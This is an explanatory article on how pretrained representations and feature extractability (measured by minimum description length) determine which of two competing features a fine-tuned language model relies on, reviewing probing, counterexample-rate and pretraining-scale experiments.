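# Pretrained representations and how fine-tuned models generalize

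## What fine-tuning data leave open, and how to measure what pretraining supplies

Developers train most modern language models in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, a model processes a very large and varied body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts missing or upcoming words well. Fine-tuning then trains the same model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as labelled sentences or requests paired with suitable answers. These examples never cover every input the model will later receive. Its behaviour on other inputs depends partly on the examples and partly on what it learned in pretraining, and researchers have spent several years trying to separate the two influences.

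A representation is the pattern of internal activations that a model produces for an input. In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, each layer represents every word or word fragment as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A feature is a property of the input that a model can detect and use, such as sentence length or whether the subject is singular. A representation can encode some features much more clearly than others.

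### Two rules for one set of labels

Suppose a developer wants a classifier that recognises sentences whose main verb ends in "-ing". All the positive training sentences have such a verb, but by accident they also all contain the word "the". None of the negative sentences has either property.

| Sentence | Contains "the" | Main verb in "-ing" | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats who chase the mice are purring. | yes | yes | 1 |
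| Cats who are chasing some mice purr. | no | no | 0 |
| Cats who chase some mice are purring. | no | yes | not in the training data |
| Cats who are chasing the mice purr. | yes | no | not in the training data |

The negative training sentence contains "chasing", but not as its main verb, so a model cannot detect the grammatical property from the letters "-ing" alone. A model that classifies by the presence of "the" and one that classifies by the main verb still give the same answer to every training sentence. Their answers differ only on sentences like those in the last two rows. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built twenty classification tasks on this pattern, each pairing a grammatical property with a superficial one.

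The "-ing" main verb is the target feature here, which determines the label. The word "the" is a spurious feature, which only occurs alongside the target in the training data. These names reflect the developer's intention, since the labels fit both features equally well. The developer can make the labels favour the target by adding sentences like the one in the last row and labelling them 0. The counterexample rate is the share of fine-tuning examples in which the spurious feature appears without the target.

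D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that score about equally well on held-out data from the training source. They distinguish this from cases in which a model scores better by using the wrong rule. One classifier for skin lesions, for instance, relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carried information about the diagnosis, so ignoring them could have lowered the score. With the cat sentences, following the intended rule would not lower accuracy, but the score does not steer training towards that rule either.

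Ordinary test sets do not show which rule a model has adopted, because they are in-distribution: their examples come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, where "the" and the "-ing" verb still occur together. An out-of-distribution test uses examples unlike the fine-tuning data, and it can separate two rules only if some of those examples make the rules disagree. Models with similar in-distribution scores can differ widely on such a test. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, 100 times on the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% in distribution. But on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where neither sentence implies the other, accuracy ranged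 from 0% to 66.2%.

### Why the starting weights belong to the inductive bias

Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, as Warstadt and colleagues point out, so a learner that generalizes must prefer some of them to others. Inductive bias is whatever causes this preference. For a network that starts from random weights, much of the bias comes from the architecture and the training algorithm. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, which also affect which solution the training reaches.

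For example, suppose the pretrained layers encode "the" as a signal of size 2 and an "-ing" main verb as a signal of size 1, with 0 for absence. Fine-tuning adjusts only two final weights, *a* for "the" and *b* for the verb, both starting at 0. For a positive training sentence, which has both features, the output is 2*a* + *b*, and the target is 1. Gradient descent, the standard method of reducing error in small steps, changes each weight in proportion to its signal, so *a* grows twice as fast as *b* and training ends at *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.2. The output is then 0.8 for a new sentence with only "the" and 0.2 for one with only the "-ing" verb. With a cut-off at 0.5, the model classifies these sentences by whether they contain "the". If pretraining had made the verb signal twice as large as the signal for "the", the same labels would have led the model to classify them by the verb.

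In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on text about the geometry of 5,175 cities, varying only the random seeds for the initial weights and data order. They then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines joining cities, using cities from only the Americas or only the rest of the world. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band. When they fine-tuned seven of the models with fourteen seeds each, accuracy varied much less, except for models near the border between failure and success. The domain is artificial, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30, so the spread comes from a few successes among many failures. Still, models with nearly the same pretraining loss evidently had different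 inductive biases on the new task.

The 100 copies of BERT all began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples, yet they disagreed widely about swapped sentences. Pretrained weights therefore cannot account for all of the inductive bias. Most of the disagreement, though, fell within one of the six main groups of test sentences, and the copies behaved fairly consistently on the other five. Perhaps chance matters most where two rules are nearly balanced, which would also fit the borderline models of Yang and Park.

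### Probes, and the trouble with accuracy

To test whether pretraining determines which feature a model uses when the fine-tuning data fit several, researchers need to measure how available each feature is before fine-tuning. They usually use a probing classifier, or probe, which Belinkov (2021) reviews in *Probing Classifiers*. A researcher runs labelled sentences through a model, keeps the representations from one layer, and trains a separate classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from those representations alone, leaving the original model unchanged. If the probe succeeds, the representations carry information about the property.

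A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how much the representations contribute, because a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe could predict these tags only by memorising words. On representations from ELMo, an early pretrained language model, a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. A linear probe, which can only weight and add the numbers it receives, did almost as well on the real tags, at 97.2%, but reached only 71.2% on the random ones.

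Hewitt and Liang recommend choosing probes with a large gap between the two scores. Other researchers prefer whichever probe performs best, since a weak probe may miss information that the representation contains. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus. Accuracy also doesn't show how many examples a probe needs to learn a feature. A probe may reach 98% on one feature after fifty examples and on another only after fifty thousand.

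### Counting the bits

Scoring a probe by description length accounts for both its accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, holds that the best explanation of some data is their shortest description (*Minimum Description Length Revisited*, 2019). *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) applied the principle to probes.

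Imagine that Alice and Bob both hold the representations of a set of sentences, but only Alice knows the labels, which record whether each sentence has a certain feature. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label costs −log₂ *p* bits. The cost is 1 bit when the probe is merely guessing between two labels, about 0.15 bits at *p* = 0.9, and close to nothing at *p* = 0.99. Bob has no trained probe at the outset, however. Online coding solves this by letting both of them train one as the labels arrive:

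1. Alice sends a first block of labels without any model. With *K* possible labels this costs log₂ *K* bits each, or 1 bit for a yes-or-no label.
2. Alice and Bob separately train a probe on the labels sent so far. They use the same design, the same algorithm and the same random seed, so they end up with identical probes.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until no labels remain.

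If the first block has *t*₁ labels, the total is

MDL = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(label | representation),

where the sum runs over all the later labels and each *p* comes from the probe that Alice and Bob had when that label was sent. In practice nobody transmits anything. A researcher trains the series of probes and adds up the costs.

Take 1,000 yes-or-no labels, of which the first 100 go out at 1 bit each. Suppose that the other 900 cost 0.1 bit on average for a feature *s* and 0.4 bit on average for a feature *t*. Then:

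- MDL(*s*) = 100 + 900 × 0.1 = 190 bits
- MDL(*t*) = 100 + 900 × 0.4 = 460 bits
- MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*) = 190/460 ≈ 0.41

A ratio below 1 means that *s* is the easier feature. Without any model, either set of labels would have taken 1,000 bits to convey. The probes for *s* and *t* may well finish with the same accuracy, because the extra bits for *t* can come from the earlier blocks, when the probe had seen few examples. Extractability in this sense is how easily a probe can read a feature from a representation, measured by how few bits it needs to convey the feature's labels.

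Voita and Titov found that a probe on ELMo's lowest layer was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). Description length was, as expected, shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). That order held across ten probe designs, whereas accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of them.

The description length still depends on the probe and the data. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) used the ratio MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*) to forecast which of two competing features a fine-tuned model would use. They trained the whole network to detect each feature instead of freezing the representations, so their description lengths measure how quickly the pretrained model can learn a feature. This is broader than what a small probe can read from fixed activations, and closer to fine-tuning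 itself. Some of their description lengths exceeded 1 bit per label because classifiers overfitted the small early blocks and then predicted later labels worse than guessing would have.

### Present, easy to extract, used

A feature is present in a representation if some probe can recover it, and easy to extract if the probe needs few bits to do so. The model uses the feature only if its output depends on it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses particular features by removing them. They trained a linear probe for a property, erased the directions in the representation that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label.

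A probe could tell from BERT's representations whether a phrase started at a given word with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Erasing this information barely changed BERT's word prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. A probe could identify detailed part-of-speech tags with similar accuracy (89.5%), but erasing that information cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Some of that drop came from deleting so much of the representation, since erasing the same number of random directions cut accuracy to 56.5%. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and only at one layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

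A probe's success may not even show that a representation encodes the property being tested. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that succeeds by identifying the word, since most words belong mainly to one category.

Elazar and colleagues examined which features a model uses to predict words, its pretraining task. After fine-tuning on a new task, the classifier may rely on a feature that the model didn't use for word prediction. How easily a feature can be extracted seems to affect whether the classifier uses it. In experiments from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), networks had learned both an easy and a hard feature. New classifiers built on their representations relied more on the easy feature even when both predicted the label equally well, and this bias grew as both features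 became more predictive.

### How much of the model fine-tuning changes

Linear probing, as a method of fine-tuning, trains only a final linear layer on top of frozen pretrained features. The procedure is the same as fitting a linear probe, but the layer is used to perform the task rather than to measure the representation. The learned rule therefore has to use the pretrained features unchanged.

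Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights, so it can strengthen a weak feature or change a strong one. A measurement taken before fine-tuning may therefore no longer describe the model afterwards.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-8 correction to it has only about 65,500 trainable numbers. LoRA can add these corrections in many layers, so it too can alter the model's internal representations.

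### The claim and what would count against it

A fine-tuned model's choice among rules may depend on how easy pretraining made each feature to extract, as well as on the labels. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) divides this claim into two hypotheses: that the fine-tuned model relies more on features that are easier to extract after pretraining, and that evidence for or against a feature in the fine-tuning data changes this reliance. Together they imply that the harder the target feature is to extract relative to the spurious one, the higher the rate of counterexamples the developer needs.

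The claim would fail if relative extractability did not predict which rule a model adopts when the labels are held fixed. It would also be in doubt if repeated fine-tuning from the same weights produced as much variation as changing the pretraining does. This could be true for some tasks, since the copies of BERT differed in how they handled the swapped sentences.

A subtler problem is that some features are easy for any network of a given design, pretrained or not. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that an untrained network's representations can already help predict which features it will use after training. If the design alone determined how easily features can be extracted, extractability would still correctly predict the rule a model learns, but pretraining would explain little of the result.

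Fine-tuning might also build missing features so easily that it hardly matters whether pretraining supplied them. Theoretical results differ on this. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which a feature absent at the start of later training stays absent. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that a small network can learn a feature unseen in pretraining from limited data. Pretraining still matters in that proof, because the same feature can fail to emerge from a random initialization. But the result contradicts the stronger claim that fine-tuning only selects among existing features.

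A correlation between a feature's extractability and the rule a model adopts would not show that one causes the other, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge about their own results. A simple feature, for example, could be easy both to probe and to learn regardless of pretraining. To rule that out, an experimenter has to change the pretraining and keep the fine-tuning data the same.

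## Tests in which two features compete to explain the labels

A fine-tuned BERT can wrongly treat "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer". A probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with more than 90% accuracy, so the error probably isn't due to missing information. The fine-tuning labels explain only part of it. Of the pairs that overlapped in this way, 90% were real implications, but the other 10% gave some evidence against judging by shared words. Lovering and colleagues, who cite both figures, asked why a model would use the less reliable of two features when it could detect both. They suspected that the less reliable feature was easier to extract, and they built artificial tasks in which they could vary the ease of extraction and the evidence in the labels separately.

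### Four kinds of example

Each task has one target feature *t*, one spurious feature *s*, and a yes-or-no label that always matches the target. This gives four kinds of example:

| Kind | Target | Spurious | Label | In the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | yes | 1 | yes |
| Neither | no | no | 0 | yes |
| Spurious-only | no | yes | 0 | in varying amounts |
| Target-only | yes | no | 1 | never |

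Spurious-only examples serve as both the counterexamples and the main test, since a model that follows *s* gets all of them wrong and one that follows *t* gets all of them right. Lovering and colleagues say that a model uses a feature to mean only that its predictions agree with that feature, which is a looser standard than the one in the experiments that erased information from BERT.

Target-only examples never appear in fine-tuning because the design imitates common practice, in which developers respond to shortcuts in a dataset by adding examples that contradict them. However many counterexamples the developer adds, the rule "answer 1 if both features are present" still gives the right label to every example in the fine-tuning data. A model can learn from the counterexamples that *s* is not sufficient, but not that *s* is unnecessary. Only a test on target-only examples can distinguish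 a model that has learned the target from one that requires both features.

The prediction is that the higher the relative extractability, MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*), the fewer counterexamples a model needs before it follows the target.

### Sequences of numbers

Lovering and colleagues first tried this on sequences of ten numbers, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. The classifier was a one-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. They started from 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither, and replaced between 0% and 50% of them with counterexamples. Four target features gave four versions of the task:

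| Target feature | MDL(*s*), kilobits | MDL(*t*), kilobits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| It has a repeated number anywhere, side by side | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| Its first and last numbers are equal | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

When the target was the presence of a 1, the LSTM classified all four kinds of sequence without error at a counterexample rate of just 0.1%, or 200 sequences in 200,000. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, it kept relying on the 2 even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data. For the difficult targets, it eventually did well on sequences with both features but not on target-only sequences, as would be expected if it had learned to require both.

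The result is clear, but the experiment has no target features of intermediate difficulty. One target is slightly easier to learn than the spurious feature, and the other three are hundreds of times harder. Lovering and colleagues wanted more features with a wider spread. The LSTM also had no pretraining, so "extractable" here means easy for this kind of network to learn from scratch. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that ease of learning matters, but it does not show that the ease comes from pretraining.

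### Grammar and its shortcuts

For the main experiment the task was to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones, generated from templates. The target features came from three areas of syntax:

- Subject-verb agreement: "the girls are playing" is acceptable and "the girls is playing" is not.
- Negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that need a suitable context like negation: "no girl ever played" is acceptable and "a girl ever played" is not.
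- Filler-gap dependencies, in which a word like "what" stands in for a missing object: "I know what you recognized" is acceptable and "I know that you recognized" is not.

Lovering and colleagues then gave the grammatical sentences a second property. Depending on the dataset, these sentences were longer, contained particular words, were in a particular tense, or had a singular noun before the verb. For example, "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical and has the singular noun "lawyer" before its verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has the same singular noun but is ungrammatical, so it is a counterexample. In all, there were 20 pairs of features. Each fine-tuning set started from 2,000 sentences, so a counterexample rate of 0.1% means about two counterexamples and a rate of 50% means about a thousand.

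They fine-tuned four pretrained transformers: BERT, RoBERTa (a BERT trained longer on more text), T5 and GPT-2. As a baseline they used an LSTM that received GloVe vectors, a fixed list of numbers for each word that takes no account of context. The same sentences could give quite different ratios in different models, as a few of the description lengths for BERT and GPT-2 show:

| Target and spurious feature | BERT: MDL(*s*), MDL(*t*) in bits | BERT ratio | GPT-2: MDL(*s*), MDL(*t*) in bits | GPT-2 ratio |
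|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agrees with subject; verb agrees with nearest noun | 305, 113 | 2.70 | 348, 463 | 0.75 |
| Verb agrees with subject; sentence opens with certain words | 12, 150 | 0.08 | 14, 629 | 0.02 |
| "Ever" in a suitable context; sentence length | 78, 300 | 0.26 | 214, 240 | 0.89 |
| Correct filler and gap; certain words present | 297, 223 | 1.33 | 425, 337 | 1.26 |

BERT could learn whether a verb agrees with its real subject more easily than whether it agrees with the nearest noun. For GPT-2, the reverse was true. So the ratio depends on the model as well as the sentences, and neither feature is simpler for every learner. The two models differ in both design and pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't show which accounts for the reversal.

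To test the prediction, Lovering and colleagues gave each pair of features a single score, the F-score averaged over all the counterexample rates and test groups. The F-score is a measure of accuracy that balances missed positives against false ones. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between this score and the ratio. The correlation is 1 if the two put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The researchers left out pairs in which the model could not learn one of the features on its own with at least 90% accuracy. For the transformers, this excluded two of the 20 pairs.

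| Model | Ratio MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*) | Difference MDL(*s*) − MDL(*t*) | MDL(*t*) alone | MDL(*s*) alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.96 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.81 | −0.26 | 0.80 |
| T5 | 0.57 | 0.73 | −0.91 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.78 | −0.56 | 0.55 |
| GloVe-LSTM | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The correlation with the ratio is statistically significant for all four transformers. Including the two omitted pairs raises the correlations slightly, to between 0.67 and 0.87. There is little to correlate for the GloVe baseline, because it learned only 11 of the 20 tasks and needed a counterexample rate of 50% for most of those.

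The evidence for *relative* extractability is weaker than the evidence for extractability in general. The difficulty of the target feature alone predicted T5's scores better than either way of comparing the two features. T5 also needed more counterexamples than the other transformers, possibly because Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned it with a linear classifier instead of having it produce text as it did in pretraining. The results also depend somewhat on which score is used. When they used the lowest counterexample rate at which a model solved the task almost perfectly, the correlation was still substantial for BERT (−0.79, negative because easier targets need fewer counterexamples) but fell to −0.29 for GPT-2, which was not significant.

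The way MDL(*t*) is measured also connects the two quantities. Target-only sentences are often impossible to write. For example, an acceptable "ever" needs a word such as "no" to license it, so the target can't occur without a superficial clue. Lovering and colleagues therefore measured MDL(*t*) by training the model to separate sentences with both features from spurious-only ones. Fine-tuning with counterexamples requires the same separation from the same model, with all its weights free to change. A model that learned this slowly in the first setting would be unlikely to learn it quickly in the second.

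The results at a counterexample rate of zero don't have this problem, because the fine-tuning data then contain no spurious-only sentences. When the ratio was high, the models still classified such sentences by their grammar. Both features fitted the labels perfectly, so something other than the labels must have led the models to favour the target feature.

### The price of a difficult target

More counterexamples in the labels can thus compensate for a harder target feature. If the target is the easier feature, the developer may need no counterexamples. If it is somewhat harder, a small share may be enough, and the required share rises as the target becomes harder relative to the other feature.

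Lovering and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that an easy feature may entirely prevent fine-tuning from bringing out a difficult one, even when the model can learn the difficult feature alone. The number sequences fit this description. The grammatical tasks fit it less well, because all four transformers eventually solved all 20 of them at some rate up to 50%, though hard targets needed higher rates. But the grammar test sets contained no sentences with only the target feature, so some of the successful models may have learned to require both features.

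A counterexample rate of 50% is also much harder to reach than it sounds, because the developer must know which shortcut the model relies on before writing the examples.

Lovering and colleagues propose that a feature is encoded well enough when the model can access it as easily as surface properties such as which words occur. On this view, probes measure a model's inductive bias. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also connect probing to inductive bias in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, after noting that conventional probing has led to paradoxical results.

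### Rewards in place of labels

Developers now do much of their fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces text, the text is scored, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring text more likely. Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment this way, using GPT-2 and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each change to the model small. The model had to continue openings of film reviews, each with a short prefix added. It received a high reward for a positive continuation if the prompt contained the target feature, and for a negative continuation if it did not. A separate model, trained to recognise sentiment, supplied the scores.

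The features were mostly details of the prefix. In one task, the target feature was a high rating out of ten, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating. The table gives the counterexample rate at which GPT-2 began to earn high rewards on prompts that had only the spurious feature.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Ratio | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening hyphen | 0.19 | 0.5 |
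| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Dollar sign, sometimes second | Hash sign | 1.33 | none |
| Dollar sign, always first | Hash sign | 1.58 | none |
| Opening hyphen | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | none |

The order matches what the earlier work predicts, but it is based on only six tasks. Cruz and colleagues also report an uncertainty of 0.05 on each of the ratios 0.57 and 0.65, so those two tasks could be in the opposite order.

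The figure of 0.5 for counting spaces needs even more careful interpretation. At that rate only a quarter of the training prompts have the target, and GPT-2's reward on prompts with both features fell sharply. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model wrote negative text for every prompt instead of learning the target. Negative text is correct for every spurious-only prompt, so such a model would get a high reward there without detecting either feature. They had also designed the target in this task to be practically impossible to extract, so the high reward probably doesn't mean that GPT-2 learned it.

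Results on target-only prompts were mixed. More counterexamples helped in the task with ratings, and the opening hyphen worked as a target even without counterexamples. In most of the other tasks, GPT-2 did not infer the best behaviour for target-only prompts from the three kinds of prompt it had seen. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a separate response for each kind or picked up some other feature. GPT-2 would also fail in this way if it required both features, and no number of spurious-only prompts would correct that.

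They also discarded runs in which the model earned low rewards on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that training had not converged and that developers normally keep only models that have improved. Because these prompts call for negative text, the filter removes models that always write positive text but keeps models that always write negative text. The surviving runs may therefore make reinforcement learning look more reliable on spurious-only prompts than it was.

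Two further tests gave the same positive relation between the ratio and the reward at a counterexample rate of zero. One used a larger GPT-2, for which Cruz and colleagues had to reuse the smaller model's description lengths, and the other replaced sentiment with toxicity. They also trained a small transformer from scratch on the number-sequence targets, with ten digits as the vocabulary. Matching first and last digits was again the hardest target, but its ratio was 0.29, compared with 0.001 for the LSTM, so ratios appear to be comparable only within one model and one dataset.

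Every task in both studies had a single spurious feature. Real fine-tuning data contain many, and a counterexample to one may not rule out the others. A pairwise ratio isn't enough to predict what the model would rely on once one spurious feature is ruled out, but it could plausibly turn to the easiest remaining shortcut.

### Preferences that need no pretraining

The network's design may account for some of the ease that these ratios measure. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen studied image classifiers using pictures of coloured, textured shapes. They first fitted linear probes to untrained networks and found that colour was the easiest feature to read, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on data in which two of the features each predicted the label perfectly. In two architectures, the trained networks favoured colour over shape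 and shape over texture. The less favoured feature sometimes became harder to read than in the untrained network.

The bias towards easy features evidently operates even when a harder feature is more reliable. In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of 32 binary digits containing an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and a difficult one, which requires combining several digits nonlinearly. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time. Once the easy feature matched it 80% of the time, the network relied mainly on the easy one, which made it less accurate than it could have been. The training set had only 256 examples, and with more data the easy feature might have had to match the label more often before the network relied on it.

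None of these networks had pretraining, but a later study connects how easy a feature is to training history. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* reports that classifiers favoured the easy feature even though the networks they were built on had learned both features well. Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and Hermann traced this to how strongly the networks represented each feature, which they measured as the share of the variation in the activations that the feature accounts for. A network may report a feature perfectly even when that share is small. In one of their networks, keeping only the two directions of greatest variation fully preserved the easy feature but reduced accuracy on the hard one to chance, and the hard one reappeared only when they kept at least four.

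Part of the imbalance arose because networks usually learned the easy feature first, and it kept growing stronger while they learned the hard one. The gap narrowed when Lampinen, Chan and Hermann taught the hard feature first. It disappeared when they also counted every pattern of inputs relevant to the hard feature, since a network can build a complicated feature from different intermediate pieces. A feature present in 10% of the examples also took up less of the representation than an equally difficult one present in half of them. If language models behave the same way, the order and frequency of features in pretraining would affect which ones a later classifier picks up.

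The bias has exceptions. Residual networks, an image architecture in which signals can skip layers, represented shape more strongly than colour, although they still learned colour fastest. When the picture contained several objects, they again represented colour more strongly. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, could also give the hard feature a slight advantage when Lampinen, Chan and Hermann combined it with some training algorithms. How fast a network learns a feature therefore does not reliably predict how strongly it will represent that feature at the end of training.

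### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. These examples are few, which makes the task more ambiguous. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 sixteen labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well. For instance, the reviews labelled 1 might all be positive and about films, and those labelled 0 negative and about restaurants. The models then labelled 1,200 texts on which the rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

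Both versions strongly favoured sentiment over surface features that would also have explained the labels, such as length, final punctuation or the presence of the word "food". They differed on pairs of sentences where the label could indicate either whether one sentence implied the other or whether the text came from a government document or a work of fiction. The base model's answers agreed with the source of the text 88% of the time. The other version, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, agreed with the source only 29% of the time and otherwise answered according to implication. The two models also differed in their pretraining data, so instruction training may not be the whole explanation.

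Si and colleagues also tried to overcome these preferences. In one condition, they replaced half of the sixteen examples with ones that fitted only the intended rule, which resembles a very high counterexample rate. This raised the instruction-trained model's average agreement with the less conventional rules from 30.5% to 51.6%, about chance. Adding a short explanation to each example worked better, with 64.3% agreement. Descriptive label words helped greatly with some rules and not at all with others. Labels that named the two sources of text raised agreement with the rule about text source from about 29% to 96%, but labels that named the presence or absence of shared words slightly lowered agreement with the rule about shared words.

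These results show that a model with fixed weights can have strong preferences among rules, which can only come from its earlier training and its design. They don't show that extractability explains those preferences. Si and colleagues point out that the measure of extractability is hard to apply to prompting, and they suggest that the model may partly be recognising a familiar task instead of learning a rule from the examples. A feature could be easy to read from the activations without belonging to any task that was common in the model's training.

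### Availability in more recent models

All of the models in these tests are several generations old, and the ones for which anyone computed the ratio were small even for their time. More recent work addresses parts of the question. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) uses a pair of factors similar to those in the competition between a target and a shortcut to explain why a model fails to recall in one language facts it learned in another. It hypothesises that during training a model comes to encode the language of a text strongly when the language is both easy to recognise and informative about the right answer, and that this strong encoding keeps the model's knowledge separated by language.

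The ratio could rank two features differently depending on which layer it is computed from. *Where meaning lives* (2026) reports linear probes for 58 properties of words, of the kind psychologists study, in ten transformer models. The results improved for every property when the representations came from words in context. The best layer varied and was never the last one, where a classifier for fine-tuning is normally attached. Lovering and colleagues avoided having to choose a layer by training the entire network.

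Even an accurate measure of availability may leave much unexplained. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) compares versions of ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, fine-tuned to recognise authorship with different scoring functions. One version performed about four times as well as another. Yet linear probes for features of style, such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of function words, gave nearly the same results at each layer in all versions, and the pretrained model already encoded these features. The gap in performance probably comes from how the fine-tuned models use the features. However, the probes measured only how well each feature could be predicted, so they could have missed differences in how easily it could be learned, as measured in bits.

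## Experiments that change pretraining and keep fine-tuning the same

A model may extract a feature easily because of its pretraining or because of its design. To separate these causes, an experimenter can give the same fine-tuning data to models with different pretraining. Their pretraining may differ a thousandfold in the amount of text, or only in the random seed.

### More text, and a late preference for grammar

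Warstadt and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining text. They trained RoBERTa models from scratch on Wikipedia and self-published books, and kept three models each at 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also included the public version of RoBERTa, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They then fine-tuned all thirteen models on the same data, from the twenty tasks that pair one of four grammatical features with one of five superficial ones.

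A model can't prefer a feature that it can't detect, so Warstadt and colleagues first ran control tasks, in which a model learns to classify sentences by a single feature, with no competing feature in the data. The test sentences use different templates from the training sentences, so recognising a template doesn't help. The score is the Matthews correlation, which is 1 when every answer is right, 0 at chance and −1 when every answer is wrong. Most models scored close to 1 on most features. The exceptions were two of the four grammatical features (the presence of an adjective and a particular verb construction), which models pretrained on less than 100 million words detected poorly.

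In the ambiguous tasks, both features fit the training labels. Each test sentence contains only one of the two features, and its correct label follows the grammatical one. The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between the model's predictions and these correct labels. It ranges from −1 for a model that always follows the superficial feature to 1 for a model that always follows the grammatical feature. A model that follows the grammatical feature on 80% of the sentences, with its errors spread evenly over the two labels, scores 0.6.

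Only the public RoBERTa showed a regular preference for grammatical features, and it still followed superficial features much of the time. When the word "the" predicted the training labels perfectly, this model usually classified by grammar anyway, which none of the others did. The other twelve models mostly preferred superficial features, although they had passed the controls for grammatical features.

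Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a small share of the 10,000 training sentences with pairs of sentences that separated the two rules. One sentence in each pair had only the grammatical feature and was labeled 1, and the other had only the superficial feature and was labeled 0. The counterexample rate is half the share in this table because it counts only the sentences labeled 0 in these pairs.

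| Words of pretraining | Share of separating sentences at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | transition incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | transition already under way at 0% |

With more pretraining, models therefore needed fewer labels to overcome a shortcut. These pairs also contradict the rule "answer 1 if both features are present", which the counterexamples in Lovering and colleagues' grammar tasks could not do.

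The models could represent grammatical features long before they preferred them. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining contributes to grammatical bias mainly by teaching a model which features matter, and less by teaching it to extract them. But the controls test whether a model can learn a feature from thousands of clear examples, and they provide little evidence about how easily it does so. Extra text may have kept making the grammatical features easier to extract after the models could detect them. In that case, the extractability account would predict the late preference. Description lengths for the thirteen models could have helped decide between these explanations.

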